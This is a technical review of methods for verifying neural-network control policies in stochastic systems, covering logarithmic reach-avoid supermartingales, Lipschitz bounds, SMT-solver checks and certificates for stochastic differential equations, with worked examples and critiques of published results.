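The paper's numerical example misprints K′ as 20. For p = 0.9999 and m(y) = 5, it gives right-hand sides of about −51.6 for the ordinary test and 145.5 for the logarithmic one. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, these figures imply τK′ = 200 and τK₀ = 0.02. The paper also states that the ordinary test would need a mesh size of about 0.000015 to reach 145.5, which implies K′ ≈ 200,000. So the example must use K₀ = 20, K′ = 200,000 and τ = 0.001. With these values, the paper correctly concludes that the logarithmic test allows a mesh more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

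For small τK₀, the gain is roughly 1/(1 − p) divided by exp(m(y)), which is 10,000/148 ≈ 67 here. The gain is 10,000 where V is zero and disappears as V approaches the unsafe level. The logarithmic test therefore helps most at states where V is low, where an ordinary RASM has the least room to decrease.

### Weighted norms

A lower theoretical minimum for L_V helps only if the verifier can compute a good bound on L_V for the trained network. The usual bound is the product of the layers' largest column sums. It allows for the case where the input with the largest column sum acts entirely through the most influential unit of the next layer, even if the connection between them is weak.

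Badings and colleagues avoid this by giving every unit a weight that reflects its influence on the output. They work backwards from the output, whose weight is 1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they add up the absolute values of its outgoing connections. The largest sum is the layer's constant, and each unit's weight is its sum divided by that constant. They then repeat the calculation for the layer before, multiplying each connection by the weight of the unit it enters.

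The paper's example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

g(x₁, x₂) = relu(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 · relu(−x₁ + x₂).

The connections into the output have sizes 1 and 2, so the output layer's constant is 2. In the first layer, the sizes of the connections add up to 4 + 1 = 5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so that layer's constant is 5. The ordinary product is therefore 2 · 5 = 10. The weighted version multiplies the first hidden unit's terms by 0.5, because its connection to the output is half as strong as the second unit's. This reduces the sum for x₁ to 0.5 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 3 and the product to 2 · 3 = 6.

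Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product. The bound is also the largest sum obtained by taking one input, multiplying the absolute weights along each path from it to the output, and adding the products. For x₁, the two paths contribute 4 and 2, which again gives 6.

### Averaged activations

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, so effects that cancel in the network add up in the bound. The remedy comes from Combettes and Pesquet (2019), who in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* study activations that are part identity and part some function with Lipschitz constant 1. Their bound is tightest when the activations are purely the identity, which makes the network linear, and it loosens as the other part grows. The ReLU is an even mixture, since

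relu(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

For a network with weight matrices A₁ and A₂ and one hidden layer between them, this splits the output into two halves. The identity half is linear with matrix A₂A₁, where positive and negative weights can cancel before we take absolute values. The other half still needs the product of the layer constants. The bound is therefore

L ≤ ½ · (‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ · ‖A₁‖).

In the example, A₂A₁ has entries 2 and 1, so its norm is 2. The bound is ½ · (2 + 10) = 6 without the weights and ½ · (2 + 6) = 4 with them. The value 4 is the exact constant, because g equals 4x₁ − x₂ wherever only the first unit is active.

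Each additional hidden layer doubles the number of terms, because its activation also splits into two parts. A network with three hidden layers needs eight products, which a computer evaluates in a fraction of a millisecond. The growth would matter for much deeper networks.

In the running example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), so A₁ has entries 1 and −1 and A₂ has entries 1 and 1. Weighted norms leave the product of the norms at 2 because both hidden units matter equally. But A₂A₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so averaging lowers L_V to ½ · (0 + 2) = 1, the true Lipschitz constant of |x|. K drops from 5 to 2.5, and the largest admissible mesh size doubles, for instance from 0.018 to 0.036 with ten noise cells.

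With the same averaging bound, the logarithmic certificate a(|x| − 0.3) has L_V = a. With ten noise cells, the verifier can guarantee a decrease of 1.32 at the edge of the target. The test requires a decrease of more than 2.5aτ, so any mesh size τ below about 0.023 is enough. The certificate |x|/0.3 proves a probability of 2/3 with a mesh size of 0.036, so raising the proven probability to 0.999999 reduces the mesh size only to 0.023. An ordinary RASM for 0.999999 would have K above 4 million and need a mesh roughly 100,000 times finer around its initial states.

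The implementation also uses a tighter bound for the dynamics. It replaces L_f · (L_π + 1) with the sum of one constant for changes in the state and L_π times another for changes in the action. In the collision avoidance task, the next state depends much more on the current state (constant 3) than on the action (constant 0.2). With a policy constant of about 6, the combined constant falls from about 21 to 4.2. Every method in the experiments, including the baseline, uses this improvement, so it does not explain the differences between them.

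### Design of the experiments

Badings and colleagues compared four versions of the learner-verifier loop, with both the logarithm and the tighter Lipschitz bounds, with only the logarithm, with only the tighter bounds, and with neither. The version with neither is their own implementation of the RASM method of Žikelić and colleagues. The policy and certificate networks each had three hidden layers of 128 units. They trained the policies for 100,000 steps using proximal policy optimisation with a penalty on the policies' Lipschitz constants. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and a time limit of 30 minutes, and counted it as failed if three or more seeds ran out of time.

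All versions refine the grid locally and keep counterexamples in a fixed-size buffer. The learner requires an expected decrease that matches a mesh size chosen in advance, which is 0.001 for most of the two-dimensional systems. A larger mesh size makes the certificate harder to train but quicker to verify, so the learner starts with a large value and lowers it by a fifth each round.

The benchmarks included the linear system, the pendulum and the collision avoidance task from the earlier RASM experiments. A harder layout of the linear system places obstacles between the initial states and the target, so the policy has to steer around them. The benchmarks also included two systems with three state variables, the triple integrator (a larger version of the linear system) and a planar robot. The table gives the highest threshold that each version verified and its average time in seconds at that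 threshold.

| System | Both changes | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.999999 (42) | 0.999999 (51) | 0.9999 (545) | 0.999 (699) |
| Linear, hard layout | 0.999999 (175) | 0.99 (668) | none | none |
| Pendulum | 0.999999 (137) | 0.999999 (218) | 0.9 (191) | 0.8 (721) |
| Collision avoidance | 0.999999 (137) | 0.999999 (227) | 0.99 (391) | 0.8 (252) |
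| Triple integrator | 0.999999 (454) | 0.999999 (1,197) | 0.9 (1,208) | fails from 0.9 upwards |
| Planar robot | 0.9999 (400) | none | none | none |

With both changes, the loop verified all four two-dimensional systems at a probability threshold of 0.999999, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.999999 at most doubled the time, although it reduces the permitted failure probability by a factor of 200,000. On the logarithmic scale, the threshold rises only from 1.6 to 13.8. A standard RASM would have to reach one million, whereas the learned logRASMs range from −20 to 75.

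At a threshold of 0.8, an ordinary RASM has to reach a value of only 5, so the logarithm has little to compress. For the pendulum at this threshold, the tighter Lipschitz bounds alone cut the time from 721 to 108 seconds, while the logarithm alone cut it to 226. At higher thresholds the logarithm helps more than the tighter bounds, and no version without it got beyond 0.9999 on any system. The hard layout and the planar robot needed both changes.

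The average times evidently leave out runs that timed out, because the collision avoidance task at 0.8 has a mean of 69 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 despite two timeouts in ten runs. They also exclude the policy's initial training, which took less than 30 seconds. According to the paper's text, the planar robot reaches the highest thresholds within ten minutes, but the results show a failure at 0.999999.

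The baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Badings and colleagues dropped the penalty on large Lipschitz constants that Žikelić and colleagues included in their loss, because it made no substantial difference when combined with the tighter bounds. The printed loss for ordinary RASMs also omits the penalty, although a steep certificate would benefit most from it. The baseline verified the pendulum only at 0.8, while the original implementation reached 0.921 with a three-hour limit. Both figures are too far below 0.999999 for the penalty to explain the gap. The code is public as *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025), so others can test such variations.

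### Four state variables and other policies

Badings and colleagues also tried a drone model with four state variables. The loop verified thresholds up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten seeds, which would count as a failure under the rule for the other systems. The networks for this system had only two hidden layers. The first grid had to be coarser, with a mesh size of 0.06 instead of the 0.01 used in two dimensions, but it still had more than 1.2 million cells, compared with 90,000 for the linear system.

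A separate experiment used initial policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C), trained for 10,000 to a million steps without a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The threshold was always 0.999999. The loop verified most of these policies, but no single setting of the training loss worked for all of them. With one setting, the loop failed on 5 of the 12 pendulum policies. With the other, it verified all 12 but failed on some TQC and SAC policies trained for a million steps on other systems. Verification tended to be slightly slower for policies trained longer, perhaps because they fit the reward too closely.

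### How good the Lipschitz bounds are

Badings and colleagues compared their bounds with those of LipBaB, an algorithm that keeps improving a bound until it is exact or time runs out. Their method took 0.2 seconds on its first call and 0.0002 seconds after that. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to produce its first bound, which was 40 percent larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. That is several times as long as a whole verifier run, so waiting for LipBaB would rarely be worthwhile.

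The table compares the bounds for the final certificates at p = 0.999999 with the theoretical minimum for each system, to show how much room for improvement remains. It omits the collision avoidance task because the paper does not fully define that task's unsafe set. The minimum values follow from the initial and unsafe sets as printed in the paper. LipBaB ran for up to ten minutes per network.

| System | Minimum L_V, ordinary RASM | Minimum L_V, logRASM | Bound of Badings and colleagues | LipBaB's range for the true constant |
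|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 870,000 | 12 | 84 | 15 to 106 |
| Linear, hard layout | 2.5 million | 35 | 545 | 92 to 421 |
| Pendulum | 3.3 million | 46 | 120 | 67 to 81 |

The logarithm removes several orders of magnitude, but the trained certificates are still steeper than they have to be. On the hard layout, the distance between the sets requires a Lipschitz constant of only 35, but the true constant is at least 92. The minimum of 35 leaves out the obstacles, which the certificate also has to guide the system around. The rest of the gap between 35 and the computed bound of 545 comes from the bound itself, which is at least 30 percent too large here and could be nearly six times the true constant.

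For the policies, LipBaB eventually found bounds about 30 to 50 percent lower. K₀ contains the product of the policy's and the certificate's constants, so errors in the two bounds multiply. Badings and colleagues suggest that combining IBP with piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics could avoid Lipschitz constants in the decrease condition, but they did not test this.

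## Exact expectations and solver-based checks

The verifiers described so far replace the expected next value with an upper bound, which costs them part of the certificate's true decrease. For some systems this loss is avoidable, because the expectation has an exact formula. A verifier can then pass the whole condition to a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a violation:

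x lies outside the target, and E[V(x')] > V(x) − ε.

If the solver finds a state x that violates the expected-decrease condition, the certificate fails there. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds at every state, and the verifier needs no grid.

In the running example, the expectation is 0.5|x| outside the target. With ε = 0.1, the solver searches for a state with |x| > 0.2 and 0.5|x| > |x| − 0.1. The second inequality requires |x| < 0.2, so no such state exists, and a single query proves the full decrease of 0.1. With ε = 0.11, the solver could return x = 0.21, which is a real counterexample because V falls by only 0.105 there.

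When the formula contains only polynomials, comparisons and logical connectives over real variables, a solver can in principle always decide it. The general algorithms can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, so in practice a solver may run out of time.

### From a program to a formula

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, built such formulas to check their neural RSMs. They considered programs with a single loop. Each pass through the loop is one step of the system, so an RSM proves that the expected number of passes is finite.

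One of their programs collects marbles until it has enough red and enough blue ones. Its two variables, red and blue, count the marbles still missing. Each pass draws a red marble with probability 0.01 and a blue one otherwise, and lowers that colour's count by one. A network with two ReLU units can represent the certificate

V(red, blue) = max(red, 0) + max(blue, 0).

To build the expectation, the verifier follows every branch of the loop body and writes each variable's new value in terms of the old values and the random draws. It substitutes these expressions into the network and then averages over the draws. A draw with finitely many outcomes only requires a weighted sum:

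0.01 · V(red − 1, blue) + 0.99 · V(red, blue − 1).

V decreases least when only red marbles are missing, falling by 0.01 on average. None of the three existing tools in the comparison could prove that this program halts.

Continuous noise has too many outcomes to list. For such programs, Abate and colleagues mostly replaced the ReLU with a square. If V(x) = (wx + b)² and the next state is x + v, then

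E[V(x + v)] = (wx + b)² + 2w(wx + b) · E[v] + w² · E[v²].

The formula uses only the first two moments of the noise, which are known for Gaussian, exponential and many other distributions. These moments may depend on the state. For example, if v is exponential with rate λ, they are 1/λ and 2/λ², and λ can be a program variable. The software could compute expectations automatically only over finitely many outcomes, and in the experiments the researchers supplied them by hand.

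Not all of these formulas were exact. One program draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, but uses the draw only to choose a branch. The probability of that branch involves an arctangent, so the solver received a small interval around the value instead. A proof that covers the whole interval is still valid, but a counterexample may rely on a value other than the true one.

### Why the formulas grow

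In the running example, let z = 0.5x be the next state before the noise arrives. Averaging a single ReLU unit over w gives three cases:

- E[relu(z + w)] = 0 if z ≤ −0.1.
- E[relu(z + w)] = 2.5(z + 0.1)² if −0.1 < z < 0.1.
- E[relu(z + w)] = z if z ≥ 0.1.

Adding the mirror-image unit gives E|z + w| = |z| if |z| ≥ 0.1, and 5z² + 0.05 otherwise. The noise smooths the kink at zero but puts a quadratic piece between the two linear ones. Averaging any piecewise-linear network over uniform noise likewise produces a piecewise polynomial.

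With one hidden layer, the expectation is a sum over units, so the length of the formula grows linearly with their number. The number of combinations of cases grows much faster, and 128 units with three cases each have about 10^61 possible combinations. If the closed loop is linear and has two state variables, at most about 33,000 of these occur, but the solver still has to rule out the rest. A ReLU policy adds two cases for each of its units. A second hidden layer in the certificate makes the averaging harder because its units apply a ReLU to sums of first-layer units, so we can no longer average the first-layer units one at a time.

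Additional noise variables make each unit's formula more complicated. With m independent uniform noise variables, the expectation of one ReLU unit can have 2^m + 1 pieces, with polynomials of degree up to m + 1. Five noise variables can therefore produce 33 pieces of degree up to six. Discrete noise keeps the pieces linear if the dynamics are linear, but the formula contains a copy of the network for every joint outcome. Five noise variables with ten values each require 100,000 copies.

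With Gaussian noise, the expectation of a ReLU unit contains the Gaussian distribution function, which is not a polynomial, so the decision procedure for polynomials no longer applies. This explains the use of squares in 2021. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics is not a polynomial either. Solvers such as dReal accept sines and exponentials, but they decide formulas only up to a numerical tolerance, so a state they report as a violation may not be one.

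### From termination to failure probabilities

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe set. The certificate V is a stochastic barrier function with β = 0, so its expected value must not rise at any safe state. V(x) then bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set from x, with no time limit.

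An exact check matters here because the condition has no margin. A program that has halted stays in the same state, so E[V(x')] equals V(x) there. The grid test requires a decrease of more than τK, so it would fail at such states on any grid. An exact solver can confirm the equality. The solver also works over all real values of the variables, while the grid methods need a bounded state space.

The verifier writes a short program that runs one step of the system and then evaluates V. PSI, a tool for exact calculations with probabilistic programs, returns the program's expected result as a formula. The solver Z3 then searches for a state that violates any of the conditions. A binary search finds a small p for which Z3 can also confirm that V stays below p on the initial states.

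The mathematical model covers more systems than this procedure can check. In the journal version, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) allow noise with any distribution, including one that depends on the state, and dynamics that jump. The proof needs no Lipschitz constant. But PSI must find a closed form for the expectation, and Z3 must be able to decide the resulting formula.

### Learning from exact counterexamples

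If the formula is exact, every counterexample from Z3 is a hard violation, so the learner-verifier loop needs no rule for choosing between retraining and refining the grid. The preprint *Quantitative Verification With Neural Networks* (2023) also describes requesting several counterexamples at least a set distance apart, since points near a known failure add little information. The printed query joins the three violations with "and" but should use "or". No state can satisfy all three, because one requires a state inside the unsafe set and another requires a state outside it.

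A nearly correct certificate can also fail an exact check. Suppose training turns the first term of the marble certificate into max(red + 0.001 · blue, 0). At red = 1 and blue = −1,000, the program is still running but V is already 0, so it cannot fall further. The weight of 0.001 should be exactly zero, which gradient descent rarely achieves. In 2021, Abate and colleagues therefore added small random changes to the trained weights, rounded them to several precisions and checked each version. For their main results, they used a setting that produced 80 to 120 candidates per round. For two programs with difficult formulas, they skipped any candidate that exceeded a solver time limit, which was 200 milliseconds for one program and 5 seconds for the other.

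The learner can estimate the expectation from samples or use the exact formula in its loss. Sampling may miss rare events. In the marble program, the success rate dropped once the probability of a red marble fell below about 0.008, because the training data then contained too few red draws. The loop also reached its 300-second time limit more often.

### Results on small programs

The 2021 experiments covered 30 programs, with ten runs each. At least eight runs succeeded on every program, and in the median run Z3 needed less than eight seconds in total. For the 18 programs from earlier work, a tool that searches for linear certificates took at most 0.02 seconds per program. The other 12 programs were new, and none of the three comparison tools could prove that they halt in finite expected time.

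In 2023, Abate and colleagues tested 17 programs that model faulty hardware or moving robots. The certificates had either one layer of one to four ReLU units, or two layers with three units and one unit. The baseline uses Farkas' lemma to find linear certificates by linear programming. It also needs a description of the reachable states, which the researchers wrote by hand. The table shows selected results, with neural bounds averaged over successful runs and times for training on samples. A dash means that the method found no certificate.

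| Program | Units per layer | Linear bound | Neural bound, trained on samples | Neural bound, trained on the formula | Learning + checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `persist_2d` | 3, 1 | – | 0.1026 | 0.1175 | 169 + 85 |
| `cliff_crossing` | 4 | 0.4546 | 0.0553 | 0.0591 | 135 + 19 |
| `repulse100` | 3 | 0.0991 | 0.0288 | 0.0268 | 17 + 5 |
| `repulse100_uniform` | 2 | 0.0991 | 0.0344 | – | 21 + 14 |
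| `faulty_concave` | 3, 1 | 0.1819 | 0.1399 | 0.1356 | 49 + 13 |
| `faulty_loop` | 1 | 0.0181 | 0.0195 | 0.0184 | 26 + 4 |
| `faulty_walk` | 1 | 0.0121 | 0.0173 | 0.0166 | 15 + 4 |

The baseline found no certificate for four programs, gave clearly worse bounds for six, and gave slightly better bounds for the remaining seven. The networks for those seven programs have a single unit, so they are hardly more flexible than a linear function. The baseline never took more than 0.4 seconds. The paper's abstract describes the neural bounds as smaller or comparable in all cases, which is generous for `faulty_walk`, where sample-based training gives a bound 43 percent higher than the linear one.

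Training caused the failure on `repulse100_uniform`. The exact expectation has sudden jumps that gradient descent could not handle. Sample-based training avoided these jumps, and Z3 could still check the result.

Some of the programs are simple enough that their true failure probability can be calculated. In `faulty_concave`, a counter must go from 1 to 10, and each pass faults with probability 0.001 while the counter is below 4 and 0.01 after that. The true failure probability is about 0.118. A linear certificate must use the higher fault probability throughout. A single hidden layer does no better, because a sum of ReLU units is always convex and this program needs a concave certificate. Adding a second hidden layer lowers the bound to about 0.136.

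In `faulty_loop`, the fault risk is always 0.001. The printed listing starts the counter at 0, which gives a true probability of 0.0198, higher than all three printed upper bounds. The bounds make sense if the counter started at 1, as in `faulty_concave`, because the true probability is then 0.0178.

The gap is far larger for `repulse100`. A robot starts at position 10 and moves two units left or one unit right with equal probability. It finishes below 0 and fails above 100. The function φ^(x − 100), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, exceeds 1 in the unsafe region. Its expected value stays constant at every step because φ^(−2)/2 + φ/2 = 1. It therefore bounds the failure probability by φ^(−90), which is less than 10^(−18). The best neural bound in the table is 0.0268. Z3 checked that certificate without any loss, so the whole gap comes from approximating an exponential with three ReLU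 units. A logarithmic certificate would suit this problem because the logarithm of φ^(x − 100) is linear in x, but the exponentials in its expected-decrease condition would generally take the check outside polynomial arithmetic.

The 2021 and 2023 benchmarks also lack neural controllers, and most of their programs have only one or two changing variables. In principle, the method can handle a ReLU policy written as nested if-statements.

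### Solver-based tools in 2025

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) gives an informal overview of the approach. A neural proof combines a proof rule, which lists the conditions a certificate must satisfy, with a trained network that an SMT solver has checked against them. The most developed software Abate names is FOSSIL, which finds certificates for properties such as stability and safety and can train a controller at the same time. FOSSIL works on models without noise, so its solver does not have to handle expectations.

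For stochastic models, the theory is more developed than the software. The overview lists supermartingale rules for termination, safety, reach-avoid problems and repeated visits to a region, as well as for all ω-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs. It names no maintained tool that builds the expectation for a general stochastic system with a neural controller and checks these rules. Abate calls for more scalable solutions, including SMT-based ones, and for better-maintained tools. He also points to work by Rickard, Abate and Margellos that uses the training samples instead of a solver to give a statistical guarantee.

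## Continuous time: certificates for stochastic differential equations

The verifiers described so far compare a certificate's current value with its expected value one step later. A real pendulum has no steps. It moves and meets disturbances at every instant, so a proof about a discrete-time model covers only an approximation of it. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes the motion directly:

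dX = f(X, π(X)) dt + g(X) dW.

The drift f is the average velocity of the state under the policy π, and the diffusion g scales the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, regardless of its earlier values.

### The generator replaces the expected next value

With one state variable, the state changes over a short time h by about f·h + g·√h·ξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable. To second order, V changes by V′ times this amount plus ½V″ times its square. The amount has mean f·h, and its square has mean g²·h plus a term of order h². Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the expected rate of change of V:

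GV(x) = f · V′(x) + ½ · g² · V″(x).

In continuous time, the expected-decrease condition becomes GV(x) ≤ −ζ, for some ζ > 0, at every state outside the target, where G is the system's infinitesimal generator. This condition has no integral over the noise, so checking it doesn't require noise cells.

With several variables, the first term becomes the sum of f_i · ∂V/∂x_i, and the second becomes half the sum of [ggᵀ]_ij · ∂²V/∂x_i∂x_j over all pairs i, j. The mixed derivatives matter when one noise source moves several variables together. For V = (x + y)² and a source that adds s dW to both variables, the second-order part is 4s². Omitting the mixed terms would give 2s², and a verifier could then accept a false certificate.

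For a continuous counterpart of the running example, take

dX = −0.5X dt + 0.5X dW and V(x) = x².

The drift contributes −0.5x · 2x = −x², and the noise contributes ½ · 0.25x² · 2 = 0.25x², so the generator applied to V is −0.75x². If the target is again |x| ≤ 0.2, V falls in expectation at a rate of at least 0.03 everywhere outside it.

The noise term in the generator has the same sign as the certificate's curvature, so noise raises the expected value of a convex V and lowers that of a concave one. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) discusses the system dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW. Without noise, the state grows without limit, but if σ exceeds about 0.89, the noise alone drives it to zero with probability one. For σ = 1, applying the generator to x² gives 1.8x², so x² fails as a certificate. Applying it to |x|^0.1 gives −0.005|x|^0.1, which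 is negative at every state except zero.

A ReLU network cannot serve as V here. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would drop the noise term. For standard Brownian motion starting at zero and V(x) = |x|, the formula gives a rate of zero at every state except the kink, yet the expected value of |X| after time t is about 0.8√t. All of this growth comes from the path repeatedly crossing the kink. Certificates for SDEs therefore use smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid or softplus, and the verifier must bound the network's first and second derivatives.

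### Stopping the process at the right moment

The generator condition is a statement about a function at individual states. To get a probability from it, we need a random process that is a supermartingale, and that depends on when we stop watching. Dynkin's formula makes the connection. If τ is a stopping time, meaning that the path so far determines whether τ has arrived, and the state stays in a bounded region until then, then under mild conditions

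E[V(X_τ)] = V(x0) + E[∫ GV(X_s) ds from 0 to τ].

The argument uses only the path up to τ, the first time that the system enters the target or V reaches the level β required on the unsafe set. Until τ, GV is at most −ζ, so V along the stopped path is a nonnegative supermartingale, and E[τ] ≤ V(x0)/ζ. The maximal inequality then gives a probability of at most V(x0)/β that V reaches β before the system enters the target, as for a discrete-time RASM.

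The continuous example uses the same initial set |x| ≤ 0.3 and unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9. The certificate (x/0.3)² again proves a success probability of at least 8/9. The certificate (x/0.3)⁴, whose generator is −0.5 times its value, raises this bound to 80/81, or about 0.988. The exponent must be below 5, because at 5 the generator is zero. The true success probability from |x| = 0.3 is about 0.996.

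A published guarantee failed at this step from function to process. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) presented two kinds of control barrier function for SDEs and claimed that both keep the system safe with probability one. One of them, the zeroing barrier, is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge, and satisfies

Gh(x) ≥ −h(x) wherever h(x) > 0.

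Without noise this is enough, because h(t) is then at least h(0) · e^(−t) and never reaches zero. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the stochastic version with pure Brownian motion, dX = dW, and h(x) = x. Here Gh is 0, which is at least −x at every positive state, but Brownian motion eventually becomes negative from any starting point.

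The original proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a small level and argues by induction over the resulting intervals. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so all these moments coincide and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

With the right stopped process, the same inequality does prove something. Suppose h is at most H on the safe set, and stop the system when h first reaches zero. The inequality implies that the mean of e^t · h(X_t), stopped at that moment, cannot fall below h(x0). Paths that have reached the edge contribute nothing to this mean, and the others contribute at most e^t · H each. Therefore

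P(still safe at time t) ≥ (h(x0)/H) · e^(−t).

This is a valid guarantee for any finite time, but it tends to zero as t grows.

Safety with probability one needs a stronger condition. The other kind of barrier in the 2020 paper, the reciprocal barrier, grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues could not repair the induction for it but found a different proof that the guarantee holds. For the barrier 1/h, the condition is

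Gh − s²/h ≥ −h² · α(h),

where s is the size of the noise acting on h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the noise does not fade near the edge, s²/h grows without limit there, so the drift away from the edge must do so too. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the safety boundary.

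A drift away from the edge of the safe set may fail to keep the system inside even if it grows without bound near the edge. With noise of size 1, a drift of h^(−1/2) leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge, while a drift of c/h prevents it if c is at least 1/2. Motors have limited force, so a safety probability below one is usually the realistic goal. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposed a zeroing barrier that bounds the probability of staying safe.

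### The first verified neural certificates for SDEs

Neustroev and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify neural certificates for continuous-time stochastic control. They want the system to reach a target without entering an unsafe set, and then to stay in the target. Their conditions use two pairs of levels, α < β for reaching and α′ < β′ for staying, with β′ < α. If nothing depends on time, the conditions are:

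- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ α at every initial state, and V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state.
- GV(x) ≤ −ζ at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ β.
- Every state with V(x) ≤ β′ lies in the target.
- GV(x) ≤ −ξ at every state in the target where V(x) is between α′ and β.

The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/β for reaching the target safely and at least 1 − α′/β′ for staying there. The proof stops the process when V leaves the range from α′ to β. By the argument above, V reaches β first with probability at most α/β. Otherwise, the process reaches the core of the target, where V is at most α′.

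The reach-avoid half of this argument is sound as long as the system cannot leave the domain on which V is checked. The half about staying is not. It applies the maximal inequality again from the moment the process enters the core, but V may rise in expectation inside the core, so the process from that moment on need not be a supermartingale. Consider

dX = −X dt + √0.02 dW, with V(x) = x², α′ = 0.02 and β′ = 0.2.

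The generator is −2x² + 0.02, which is at most −0.02 wherever V is at least α′. The noise never fades, so the state eventually leaves every bounded interval, and the probability that it stays within |x| < 0.45 forever is zero. Yet the theorem would guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 once the state is in the core. Each time V rises to a value v between α′ and β′, the chance that it reaches β′ before falling back to α′ is at most v/β′, but such rises happen infinitely often.

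The paper assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, which excludes this example but also the paper's own pendulum. The assumption also doesn't close the gap, because the drift could still push the state out of the core repeatedly. Requiring GV ≤ 0 inside the core as well would close it. The continuous example meets this requirement, since −0.75x² is never positive. But at a minimum of V, the gradient is zero and the curvature is not negative, so the requirement generally rules out noise that persists there.

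In the talk abstract *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) describes the general danger of confusing a certificate, which is a function, with the random process used in the proof. One function can give rise to many processes, depending on how we stop, shift or time-compensate it. He says this confusion is common, even among practitioners.

### Bounding the derivatives of a network

For a network with one input and one hidden layer, V(x) = Σ a_j · s(w_j · x + b_j), the chain rule gives

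V′(x) = Σ a_j · w_j · s′(w_j · x + b_j) and V″(x) = Σ a_j · w_j² · s″(w_j · x + b_j).

If s is tanh, s′ lies between 0 and 1 and s″ between about −0.77 and 0.77. V″ depends on the squares of the first-layer weights, so large weights loosen the bounds on V″ more than the bounds on V. In deeper networks, every hidden layer adds a term to the second derivative. With two hidden layers, one term is the curvature of the second layer times the squared slope of the first, and the other is the slope of the second layer times the curvature of the first.

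These formulas give GV as an explicit function of x, which a computer can evaluate like another network with the same weights. Neustroev and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and use interval bound propagation to bound V and GV over each box. The generator printed in their paper omits the mixed derivatives. This doesn't affect their two benchmarks, because each noise source in them acts on a single variable.

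Interval bounds on GV are much looser than those on V. In the continuous example, −x² is at most −0.04 and 0.25x² is at most 0.0625 on the cell [0.2, 0.5]. Adding these bounds gives an upper bound of 0.0225 on GV, which would allow V to rise, although GV is actually at most −0.03 there. Splitting the cell at 0.35 lowers the bounds to about −0.009 and −0.06, so both halves pass. Neustroev and colleagues often saw valid-looking cells fail in this way, so their verifier splits failing cells along every axis, up to a fixed depth.

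The printed rule selects too few cells to test. It selects only cells whose bounds on V lie entirely between the two outer levels, α′ and β, so it skips cells that straddle one of these levels, even though they can contain states where the theorem requires a decrease. Selecting every cell whose bounds overlap the range would be sound.

Training needs no simulated next states, because the learner can compute GV exactly at any sampled state. The loss penalizes the product of the layers' norms, as in earlier methods. Training uses a target ratio β/α of 40 to leave room for loose bounds, although a probability of 0.9 requires only 10.

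The experiments used a pendulum with a neural controller and a two-variable geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise is proportional to the state, with a linear controller. The pendulum's policy had hidden layers of 64 tanh units, and its certificate had two hidden layers of 32. The pendulum starts near its lowest position and has to reach the upper half of its circle at moderate speed. Both probability thresholds were 0.9, and each result is an average over five random seeds on a laptop:

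| System | Initial cells | Verifier runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 160,000 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 40,000 | 11.2 | 21.1 |

Verification took about 48 seconds in total for the pendulum and four minutes for the other system, not counting training. The certified reach-avoid probabilities have the same gap as the neural barrier functions of Mathiesen and colleagues. The unsafe sets cover only parts of the domain's edge, so a path could leave the domain without entering them.

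### Training on the verifier's bounds

*Training with Hard Constraints* (February 2026) closes that gap by counting the edge of the domain as unsafe, and drops the requirement to stay in the target. Its main change to the learner-verifier loop is to put the verifier's bounds into the loss. For each cell, the loss measures how far the worst value allowed by the bounds violates each condition:

| Condition | Loss for a cell |
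|---|---|
| V ≥ 0 everywhere | max(−lower bound on V, 0) |
| V ≤ 1 on the initial set | max(upper bound on V − 1, 0) |
| V ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set | max(1/(1 − p) − lower bound on V, 0) |
| GV < 0 between the target and the unsafe set | max(upper bound on GV + a small margin, 0) |

The total loss is a weighted sum over all the cells that touch the relevant sets. If it reaches zero, every condition holds at every state, so training has also proved the certificate valid. The bounds are differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can tighten them by changing the network.

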